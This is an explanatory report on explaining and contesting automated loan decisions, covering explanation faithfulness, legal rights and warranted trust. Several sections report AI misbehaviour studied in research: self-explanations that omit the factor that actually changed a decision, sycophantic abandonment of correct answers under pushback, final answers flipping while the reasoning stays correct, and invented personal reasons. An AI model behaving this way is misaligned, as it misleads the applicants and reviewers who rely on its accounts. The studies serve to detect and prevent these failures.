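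Fluent wording may also add less information than it seems to. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compared SHAP attributions alone with the same kind of attributions plus a written narrative. Two language models, acting as judges, predicted whether a model's output would rise, fall or stay similar after a change. They were right 53.3% of the time with the attributions alone and 57.9% with the narrative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always answering "rise" would have scored 47%. The judges weren't people, but the result gives no reason to think the narratives contained much extra information about the model.

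### When the model explains itself

In all these systems, one model makes the decision and a separate program explains it. If a language model makes the decision, a lender could ask it why. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the answer is unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that asking for an explanation can itself change the decision.

Testers can find out whether the stated reasons match the decision by changing the input.

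1. Give the model a case and record its decision and its explanation.
2. Change one detail and leave everything else the same.
3. Ask someone who has read the explanation, but not the new decision, to predict what the model will now decide.
4. Give the model the changed case and compare its decision with the prediction.
5. If the decision changed, check whether the explanation mentioned that detail.

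*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a case where a model's explanation failed to predict its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predicted that a woman earned more than $50,000 a year and gave her occupation as the main reason. The testers then changed her race from white to Black and her marital status from never married to divorced. Her job was the same and the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so a reader would expect the same answer. Instead, the model predicted that she earned less.

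This shows that the explanation left something out, but because the testers changed two details at once, it doesn't show which one mattered. A lender investigating possible discrimination would have to change them separately. It would also have to rule out chance reversals, since *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that even removing a comma can change a language model's output. Testers should run each version several times and include some edits that don't affect the meaning. If those edits reverse the decision as often as changing the race does, the reversals point to an unstable model rather than a hidden reason.

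An unchanged decision is also hard to interpret. Removing the loan applicant's income from the scorecard would lower her score from 22 points to 10, but the lender would refuse her either way. A tester who saw only the two refusals might wrongly conclude that income didn't count. If the model produces a score, the tester should compare scores as well as decisions.

An easier test is to ask the model what change would have reversed its decision, then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts the explanation as faithful only if the model's prediction flips. It also measures how small the change is, since rewriting the whole case could flip almost any decision.

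These explanations can still be useful despite failures like the income example. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that language models' explanations of themselves help others predict their behaviour, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found the same with both human participants and language models as judges. The size of the benefit depended on the judge and on how the researchers had changed the cases. An explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor a user most needs to know. A lender should treat a language model's account of its own decision as a hypothesis to test, and shouldn't send it to an applicant as the reason for her refusal.

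### Giving way to a groundless objection

A system that starts with the right answer may still abandon it when the user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it by disputing a model's answers to questions. The objections escalate from a bare "I don't think that's correct", followed by a different answer, to versions backed by a justification, a citation and an abstract. The study counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. The distinction matters in a dialogue about decisions because a model that never changed its answer would avoid sycophancy but also reject every valid complaint.

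Recent studies disagree about whether challenging a model does more to correct wrong answers or to make it abandon correct ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without any content made models give up correct answers but didn't lead them to repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) is more encouraging. When a limit on reply length cut off a model's reasoning, the two kinds of change occurred together, and suppressing one suppressed the other. When models had room to finish, the two no longer occurred together, and corrections became the larger effect. Reply length may partly explain the disagreement. A designer who wants short, chatty replies should at least let the model reason at length before replying.

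More reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under pressure for eight turns. In the models that reasoned well, the most common failure was that the written reasoning stayed correct while the final answer switched to the wrong one, so someone who reviewed only the reasoning would have missed the error.

Long conversations seem to make sycophancy worse. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found higher rates of sycophancy in all three of its models when the user gave an opinion over several rounds instead of one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which seventeen language models conformed more as users repeated the pressure.

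Whether challenges do harm overall also depends on how often the model was right initially. Suppose it is right in 90 cases out of 100 and, when challenged, changes a tenth of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects half of its wrong ones. It loses nine correct answers and gains five. If it had been right in only 60 cases, it would lose six and gain twenty. A lender therefore needs both rates, measured on cases like its own.

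In the loan dialogue, the system should never change a calculated value because the applicant insists it is wrong. If she says she would have 45 points without the missed payment, the system should rerun the scorecard and answer 37 again. The scorecard can't establish whether she missed the payment, so her tenancy agreement is a reason for the system to withdraw that claim, but repeated denials are not.

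When the system holds its position, it has to do so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that people sometimes read a reply that contradicts a false belief as neutral or even as agreement. Affirming phrases and hedges around the correction probably cause this. An applicant who reads "You're right that records can be wrong, and we understand your concern" might think the lender had removed the entry. The reply should begin with the status of the dispute: "The missed payment is still on your file."

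### Building a story from earlier turns

An AI system can also use details from a long conversation to give explanations that sound personal but may not be true. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) describe a man called David who plans a weekend trip with an AI travel assistant. He says that he likes the outdoors, has a limited budget and is travelling with a child. When he asks why the assistant recommended a particular destination, it replies that it chose family-friendly parks over cities because he had mentioned the child and his taste for outdoor activities.

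David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those preferences shaped the recommendation or the assistant built a reason from them afterwards. Everything it repeated about him is true, which makes the explanation more convincing but not more faithful. The scenario is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A tester could replay the conversation without the detail about the child. If the assistant still recommends the same parks, that detail probably wasn't needed for the choice, and the outdoor preference alone might have been enough. The tester should also remove the budget, which the assistant didn't mention in its explanation. If the recommendation changes, the explanation left out something that mattered.

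The loan applicant tells the system that she has moved house. A language model might then write, "Because you moved recently, we could not be sure of your financial stability." This fits the conversation and sounds like something a lender would say, but the scorecard has no entry for moving. To prevent such replies, the system should keep what the user says in conversation separate from the inputs to the decision and draw its reasons only from those inputs.

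### Reading too much into a correct answer

Users can also reach false conclusions from a faithful explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants looked at a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single input varied. They usually understood what each explanation showed, but when a question went beyond what the explanation showed, they rarely said that they couldn't tell.

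Four of the nine, for example, used the attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. One reasoned that because three inputs had lowered the score, their values must be too low and the applicant should raise them. Seven assumed that the inputs in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important in the original decision. The loan applicant could make a similar mistake. She sees that eight months in her job took 9 points off her score and might assume that ten months would restore some of them. The list of points doesn't show whether it would, and the scorecard may give no credit until she reaches twelve.

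Showing participants all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation. People often used the new explanation to confirm what they already believed. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first says why the current explanation can't answer the question, then provides one that can.

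They tested it online with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation with a short note about what it meant, a second could question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

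| Support | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and gives a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full version of the chatbot probably learned more than just to choose "cannot tell", because they also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. They scored 80.4% on these with the attribution, against 67.6% for those who had only the note. But they still missed over a third of the limits, shortly after the chatbot had pointed such limits out to them.

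The loan system should therefore state the explanation's limits when the user's question suggests a mistaken inference. If the applicant asks how many points she would regain at ten months, the system should tell her that the list shows only her current deduction, then rerun the scorecard with ten months. If every reply included every possible warning, she would probably miss the one she needs.

### Checking the loan dialogue

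Before releasing the system, testers can check that each statement in its replies traces to a calculation or a record.

| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "You have 22 points." | The scorecard's total |
| "Without the missed payment, you would have 37." | The scorecard, rerun without that entry |
| "In four months you could pass with 31." | The scorecard, rerun with twelve months in the job |
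| "A phone company reported the missed payment." | The source recorded with the entry |
| "The payment was yours." | Nothing; the file contains only the company's report |
| "Because you moved recently, we refused you." | Nothing; moving is not an input |

A program can compare the numbers in a reply with the model's and block the reply if any don't match. Words such as "because" and "mainly" are harder to check automatically, so the designer should define them. For example, "mainly" could refer only to the largest deduction.

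Testers should also ask the same question in different words, at different points in the conversation and after an objection that adds no evidence. "What if the missed payment came off?" and "How would I score without that phone bill?" should both produce 37. When testers then submit the tenancy agreement, the system should change what it claims about the missed payment but still answer 37 to both questions. The answers must also match the scorecard that made the decision, because a system can be consistently wrong. A system using the uncorrected argument graph described earlier would have told her every time that a longer job history wouldn't help.

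Finally, testers should ask questions that can't be answered from the lender's records, such as who opened the phone account. A good reply would be, "I don't know. The file shows only that the company reported a missed payment under your name and an address where you have lived." A system that said "I don't know" to everything would also pass this test, so testers should mix in questions that can be answered from the records.

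## Deciding when a challenge should change the decision

In the loan dialogue, the system withdrew its claim that the applicant missed a payment and sent the entry to a reviewer. Someone still has to decide whether her objection is good enough to reverse the refusal.

A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was right and wants to change her circumstances so that the next one is different, while an applicant who contests the decision believes it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the difference in terms of what the lender is trying to predict, which is whether the applicant will repay. Successful recourse makes her someone who will repay and changes the decision too, while successful contestation changes only the decision, because she was already someone who would repay.

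Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative but contestation is adversarial, since a lender may not want an applicant to find its mistake. One counterfactual explanation will also rarely serve both purposes, because advice on recourse has to concern things the applicant can change, such as her time in a job, while grounds for contesting a decision are often things she can't change, such as her race or age.

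### What makes a decision wrong

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call a lending decision normatively correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. "Normative" refers to the lender's own aims, which need not be morally good.

The lender cannot observe in advance who will repay, so it estimates a probability and chooses a cut-off. Let x be the applicant's true facts, p(x) the true probability that people with those facts repay, and τ the cut-off. The epistemically correct decision, meaning the correct one given the evidence, is to approve if p(x) > τ and otherwise refuse. But the lender has only a model's estimate, p̂, and the facts on file, x̃, so it approves if p̂(x̃) > τ. This decision can be wrong because the estimate is inaccurate or because the facts on file are.

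A decision can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect, or the reverse. Suppose the cut-off is 90 percent and an applicant's true chance of repaying is 95 percent. Approving her is epistemically correct. If she then loses her job and defaults, the approval was normatively incorrect, although the lender did nothing wrong by its own standards. In the reverse case, a lender might refuse an applicant because of a bill that belonged to someone else, when she would have defaulted anyway. The lender should still overturn the refusal once it learns about the bill, because it had no good reason to refuse her.

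Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, with the strongest at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | In a loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether this person would repay | The lender refused someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't follow from the true facts and probabilities | On her true facts, her chance of repaying is above the cut-off |
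| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for someone with similar facts | The lender would wrongly approve or refuse a person much like her |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar facts | The model underrates a person much like her, who may pass anyway |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to overturn its refusal. Both rely on principles the lender has already accepted, which is useful because most disputes never reach a court. An applicant who says that the pass mark is too strict, or that the data reflect past discrimination, is instead contesting the decision on ethical grounds. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can do this, but they don't examine such challenges.

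### Why an odd explanation is not enough

People often hope an explanation will expose a bad decision by revealing something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example with a decision tree they trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. The model refused one person a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this person's chances.

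Two nearly identical requests should normally get the same answer, so one of these decisions is probably wrong. But the explanation doesn't show whether the model should have approved the smaller loan or refused the larger one. The model was poor, since it was right in 68 percent of test cases and approving everyone would have been right in about 70 percent. The argument doesn't depend on its accuracy, though, because Freiesleben and colleagues back the argument with a general proof and invented counterexamples.

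In the counterexamples, each person has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying. The correct cut-off is 0.5, but a faulty model approves people between about 0.25 and 0.75. It therefore refuses someone at 0.2 and would approve someone at 0.26. The person at 0.2 could fairly complain that two such similar people should get the same decision, but the correct decision for both is refusal. The counterfactual has exposed a real error, which is that the model would approve the person at 0.26.

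LIME can show even less about whether a decision is correct. Around 0.6, the same model's estimate falls as the feature rises, so LIME would show a higher value counting against people when it should count for them. Yet the model correctly approves everyone near 0.6, and only its probabilities are wrong.

The Anchors method finds a small set of facts, called an anchor, that almost always determines the model's decision in similar cases. For another model trained on the German data, one anchor combined a particular range of checking-account categories with a loan period of more than 31.5 months, and the model refused everyone who fitted it. Suppose someone believes that applicants with high savings deserve approval even for loans that long. Ten people in the training data fitted this anchor and had high savings, so if the belief is right, the model is wrong about people like them. An applicant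 without high savings can't use their case to overturn her own refusal. If she does have high savings and the belief holds without exception, her challenge should succeed, but the proof comes from the belief rather than the anchor.

All of this assumes that people's intuitions are right, but sometimes they're wrong. For example, two applicants aged 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but only the 18-year-old is old enough to take out the loan.

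Weak evidence of an error may still justify a review. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, the evidence needed to start a review, from an overturn standard, the evidence needed to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard, so the evidence need only show a serious possibility of error. An odd explanation might sometimes meet that standard. But most models make errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a determined search could probably find an oddity near almost any applicant. A lender could reasonably use such oddities to check its model, but reopen a case only when the oddity involves the facts that decided it.

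### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong input values, conflicting results from equally good models, and neglected facts that outweigh the rest.

The false missed payment is a wrong input value. If the applicant can prove the true facts, and the model would decide differently on them, the refusal is epistemically contestable. With the entry removed, she has 37 points and passes. This assumes that the scorecard is right about people with her true record, but a lender that denied this would be rejecting the basis of its own refusal. The error also has to be large enough to change the decision. If the lender had instead understated her income by an amount worth 3 points, correcting it would bring her only to 25, so the lender should fix the record but the refusal would stand.

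People can find such errors only if they can see what is on file. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The figure might be out of date or mistyped. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio and give a limit she knew she already met. Errors like this are random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably find them. It is much easier for the bank to ask Aisha whether its record is right.

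Freiesleben and colleagues require the applicant to "prove" her true facts but don't set a standard of proof. That omission could decide the loan dispute, because she may have no way to prove that she never opened a phone account. Since the lender relies on the entry, she should only have to give a good reason to doubt it, one that the phone company can't answer.

The second kind of evidence comes from rival models. Training a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the seed for the random steps. If a lender repeated the process with different choices, it would get a group of models that perform about equally well but can give different results for the same person. This group is called a Rashomon set. Suppose the lender's scorecard has such a rival.

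| Entry | Lender's scorecard | Rival scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 40 | 40 |
| Income | +12 | +10 |
| Six years as a customer | +5 | +6 |
| Eight months in the job | −9 | −7 |
| Debt | −11 | −10 |
| A missed payment | −15 | −8 |
| Total | 22, refuse | 31, approve |

The applicant qualifies under the rival scorecard even with the missed payment on file. If both scorecards predict repayment equally well, the lender can't justify the refusal by saying that its own scorecard is more accurate.

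A single rival model proves little, because either side could keep training models until one gave the result it wanted. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore call for a random sample of models, drawn without regard to the person's own facts. Suppose the lender trains 100 models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Depending on the correct decision, either 70 or 30 of the models are wrong, so a lender that picked one at random would have at least a 30 percent chance of misjudging her.

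This minimum can never exceed 50 percent, so it can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Also, only refused applicants complain, so if the lender approved everyone whom any equally good model would approve, it would lend to many people below its intended cut-off, while nobody would challenge the approvals that other models would have refused. Disagreement between models is a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the refusal automatically. The calculation also assumes that the facts on file are right, so the lender should settle the dispute about the missed payment first.

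The third kind, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, consists of facts the model never used. Suppose the missed payment really was the applicant's, but she can show that she has paid her rent on time for six years and that each payment was larger than the loan instalment would be. The scorecard has no entry for rent, so its prediction might be right for most people with 22 points but wrong for those who also have her rent record. Since nobody can observe whether she will repay, such evidence is often the closest she can get to showing that she would.

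In support, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra facts don't cause an ideal predictor to make more mistakes on average, since it can ignore any that don't help. But the proof assumes the predictor sees the extra facts about everyone, while a real applicant chooses what to submit. She will mention the rent she paid but perhaps not the money she never repaid her brother. A reviewer should therefore ask for ordinary complete records, such as a year of bank statements, as well as the documents she selects. Rerunning the scorecard can't show how many points her rent is worth, so she has to explain why it matters, and the reviewer has to use judgement.

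Huang and Grote give a similar medical example. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95 percent of people, he has a specific reason to think he is among the other 5 percent.

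### Letting the person choose the questions

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals can be strong evidence when the complaint is about discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder who scored badly on employers' personality tests. If a better score would have got him an interview, that would support his complaint, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and had little to do with the job. The counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own. It shows a fault in the decision itself, because the employer used a fact it had no right to use. This example doesn't contradict the proof by Freiesleben and colleagues, who leave discrimination aside.

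An employer is unlikely to volunteer such a statement. Most refusals have many true counterfactuals, and the employer could choose a harmless one, such as "If you had had a PhD, you would have got the job." Providing every relevant counterfactual would also be difficult, because some changes may affect the decision only in combination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Testers would therefore have to try combinations as well as single changes. If each suspect feature has one alternative value, there are seven changes to test for three features and 1,023 for ten.

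Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should choose a limited number of "what if" questions themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information from its outputs.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try alternative inputs, and neither they nor Huang and Grote consider a single counterfactual chosen by the lender sufficient. They differ on how far the lender's interests conflict with the applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the lender wants to find good borrowers and will welcome evidence that it has turned one away, while Huang and Grote assume that it may prefer to hide its mistake. An applicant can't tell which kind of lender she has, so it is safer to design for one that may hide its mistakes.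 The two accounts also fit different stages of a dispute. Evidence of a serious possible error could open a review, and the reviewer could then look for stronger evidence before reversing the decision.

### Holding an organisation to its own rules

A lender can also lose a dispute because it broke its own rules. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal dialogue for such disputes, starting from the point that an explanation may be true without justifying the decision. If a lender says it considered the applicant's age, that may explain the refusal, but it could also be evidence of illegal discrimination. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to cite a legitimate rule, such as one requiring the loan to end before the applicant retires.

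The person affected by the decision can challenge the data, the algorithm or the result. She might argue that a fact is wrong, that the organisation applied the wrong rule, or that it treated her adult children as dependants. The organisation's representative begins by stating the decision and has to give a reason if she denies it. In one example, the lender says that she can't apply for a youth loan because she is over 18. She replies that she can, because she is unemployed and under 25. The lender could then point to an ID card that gives her age as 26. The parties continue until one has no strong enough reply. If that is the lender, her appeal succeeds, which can oblige the lender to take a step such as reconsidering the application.

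Suppose the lender's policy is to count a missed payment only if the company that reported it had checked the customer's identity, and the phone company matched the loan applicant by name and address alone. The refusal then breaks the lender's policy, even if nobody finds out whose bill it was. None of the three kinds of evidence from Freiesleben and colleagues would give her this argument.

She could also argue that the lender approved someone just like her. On its own, this argument has the same weakness as the odd counterfactual, because the lender may have been wrong to approve the other person. It becomes a good argument if the lender has a rule requiring it to treat similar applicants alike.

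By default, Dignum and colleagues rank arguments based on facts in the system's input as the strongest. People can dispute errors in those facts, but a careless implementation could still let the phone company's report outweigh the tenancy agreement just because the report was on file first. The organisation would also write the list of arguments it accepts, although Dignum and colleagues suggest people should be able to contest it too. They report no test with people in their short paper.

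### Who can reverse the decision

The system that talks to the applicant should have limited powers. It can withdraw a claim, rerun the scorecard and order a check. It could also reverse a refusal on its own if the phone company confirmed that it had named the wrong person and the corrected application passed. A case that needs judgement, such as one where a tenancy agreement conflicts with a signed contract, should go to a person who has the authority to disagree with the model. That person needs to weigh the evidence, because entering the same data again would only reproduce the score of 22.

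Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people are more likely to accept a decision if they can have it reviewed impartially. In a private company, this could mean an appeals team separate from the people who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. Abiri also wants short, published deadlines, and says that silence shouldn't count as a refusal. Reviewers should have guaranteed access to the information they need, including material about the model, and should have to answer every substantial point.

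A good dialogue record would give the loan reviewer most of this information:

- the inputs, the scorecard version and the pass mark behind the refusal
- every claim that either party has made, accepted or withdrawn, and which ones are still in dispute
- the tenancy agreement and the phone company's report themselves
- each rerun of the scorecard, with the exact change and the result
- any question that the system couldn't answer, such as who opened the phone account
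- the date of her objection and the deadline for a reply

A summary can't replace the record. A language model might shorten the applicant's position to "Customer accepts the phone company's report" when she accepted only that the company had made a report, not that it was true. A reviewer who saw only the summary would think she had conceded. With the full record, the reviewer can see that the account's opening date is still missing and ask the phone company for it.

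Another risk is that the conversation will replace the appeal. The applicant may leave the chat believing she has appealed, although no person has read what she wrote. The lender has an incentive to let this happen, because chat is cheaper than human review. Abiri warns about procedures that organisations display but that change very little. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. The board has made Meta more transparent, but relying on the company can limit the board's independence and access to data.

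To avoid this, when an applicant denies a fact, the system should open an appeal unless she says otherwise, and give her a reference number and a deadline. Time spent in the chat shouldn't count against her time to appeal, and she should be free to skip the chat altogether. The lender should publish how many disputes reach a person and how many lead to a reversal. If thousands of people dispute their files and no refusal is ever reversed, either the files are remarkably accurate or the reviewers aren't really reconsidering the decisions.

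### What the law requires

The law already gives applicants some of these protections, but none of the main rules in the EU, the UK or the US requires a dialogue.

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the applicant can ask the lender what data it holds about her and where it got any data she didn't supply. The answer should identify the phone company. If the decision was automated, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

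Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Lenders can't easily avoid this by buying a score from someone else. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

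In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the court explained what Article 15 requires. A phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get the result from the personal data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

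That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider insufficient for contesting a decision. In their view, the GDPR arguably also entitles people to test alternative inputs, learn whether rival models disagree and submit new facts. The right to express a point of view gives good support for the last of these, while the other two rest on more ambitious interpretations.

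Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. A person who believes such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a person makes the final decision. AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). But a simple scorecard with points set by hand might not legally count as an AI system.

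It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply to lenders. The Act's original timetable, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was not among the exceptions. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for credit scoring and similar high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the amendment didn't postpone still apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* doesn't list Article 86 among the changes, so the right to an explanation probably applies already. But that right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and a lender could argue that it owes no explanation until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027, though it would be safer to provide one now.

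The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

US federal law has no general right to contest an automated decision, but it does have specific rules for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a refused applicant to the main reasons for the refusal. A letter listing the loan applicant's missed payment, debt and short time in her job could be enough, and would resemble a brief feature attribution. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that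 she can dispute errors. The agency then has to investigate, usually within 30 days, and must correct or delete any entry it can't verify. This would help her a great deal, because she wouldn't have to disprove the entry herself. But the Act doesn't require the lender to reconsider her loan once the entry is gone.

A lender could comply with all of these laws through letters, forms and a competent reviewer. The applicant's right to express her view obliges the lender to hear her, but not to let her question each answer it gives. A dialogue system could help by collecting her evidence and answering her questions before a reviewer takes over. The system can't satisfy Article 22 alone, because she is entitled to human intervention.

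## Defining and testing warranted trust

Suppose the applicant in the loan dialogue believes the system's calculation that she would have 37 points without the missed payment. A loan officer reads the exchange and decides to rely on the system's advice in future. Both now trust the system more, but they might have come to trust a faulty system just as much if its answers had sounded as good.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) offer definitions that separate these cases. A person trusts a system when she believes it can keep a particular commitment, which they call a contract, and accepts that she will be worse off if it doesn't. Trust therefore requires risk. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks losing a loan she deserves. Someone who already knows the answer risks nothing by asking a system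 to confirm it, so a study that asks people whether they trust a system with a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

The commitment has to be explicit, because a user can have good reason to trust a system to keep one commitment but not another. The loan applicant has at least four commitments to consider.

| Commitment | Her grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|
| The system adds up the points correctly | She can check the sum |
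| People who score 30 or more usually repay | She would need the lender's repayment records |
| The entries on her file are hers | She has evidence that one isn't |
| The system withdraws claims it can't support | She has seen it withdraw one |

Trust in a model's correctness can also be limited to certain kinds of cases. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time overall but more often on some kinds of cases. In credit scoring, these might be particular groups of applicants. An explanation that reveals this pattern gives a loan officer grounds to trust the model about those groups, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

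### Trust that follows trustworthiness

Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so she will often be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, she would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted, even if the model always performs well. Distrust is also warranted when a system's failings cause it.

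Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand how the system actually reached its decision, and that reasoning has to match her idea of good reasoning. For example, a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from outside evidence of how the system behaves, such as an expert's opinion, its results in use or its performance on test cases. A patient might trust a doctor in this way because of the doctor's long history of correct diagnoses.

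Their proposed test follows from the definition.

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by damaging the model, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

Users' trust in a system is warranted to the extent that it changes when the system gets better or worse. Damaging a model to test this can also make its replies slow or garbled. Users who trusted it less only for that reason would still trust a bad model that replied quickly and clearly. The tester should therefore change the quality of the model's decisions while keeping the speed and clarity of its replies the same. Jacovi and colleagues themselves say that methods for checking whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

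### Surviving a challenge as evidence

The best argument for dialogue starts from a condition that Jacovi and colleagues place on outside evidence: an evaluation is trustworthy only if systems that can't keep the commitment fail it. Most fixed explanations don't meet this condition, because the lender decides what to include and, as the loan example showed, a list of points is the same whether or not an entry is true. When the applicant chooses the questions, the lender can't prepare only the convenient answers. If she asks who reported the payment, a system with no record of this should fail immediately.

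Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound system produces a convincing fixed explanation 95% of the time, and a flawed system does so 90% of the time. Reading a convincing explanation should then raise her confidence that the system is sound only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose she challenges the system five times. A sound system answers each challenge well 95% of the time, and a flawed system does so 60% of the time. A sound system would then answer all five well 77% of the time, but a flawed one only 8%. If the system answers all five well, her confidence should rise to 91%.

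The calculation assumes the five challenges are independent. She would learn little more from five versions of the same question than from one. She also has to know what to ask, and the answers support only the commitment she tested. A good answer about who reported the missed payment is no evidence that the scorecard predicts repayment.

There is a better case for treating challenges from experts as evidence. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes how a system called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. The scientists behind the proposal largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory tests supported their view of the drug. The debate helped establish where people could rely on the system's output.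 But those critics knew the biology and had time to investigate, whereas a loan applicant may have ten minutes and no idea how phone companies identify their customers.

### Why a track record might be enough

Computational reliabilism holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. She doesn't need to know how it works inside. Most people trust a thermometer in the same way, without questioning it. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, and Durán later extended it to machine learning. If the lender's scorecard has correctly predicted repayment for thousands of people, a loan officer learns more from that record than from questioning the scorecard at length.

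The claim that a track record is enough is a serious challenge to dialogue, and it is probably right for routine advice. But Durán doesn't go that far. He writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", and he also wants evidence that the algorithm fits established knowledge and has stood up to scrutiny by the relevant community.

One of Durán's examples is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their ID photos. They reported an accuracy of about 95%, which fell to 48% when they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels. This suggested the original result wasn't a technical accident. Durán argues that they still had no justification for judging from someone's face that he was a criminal, since the network had no connection to anything known about crime.

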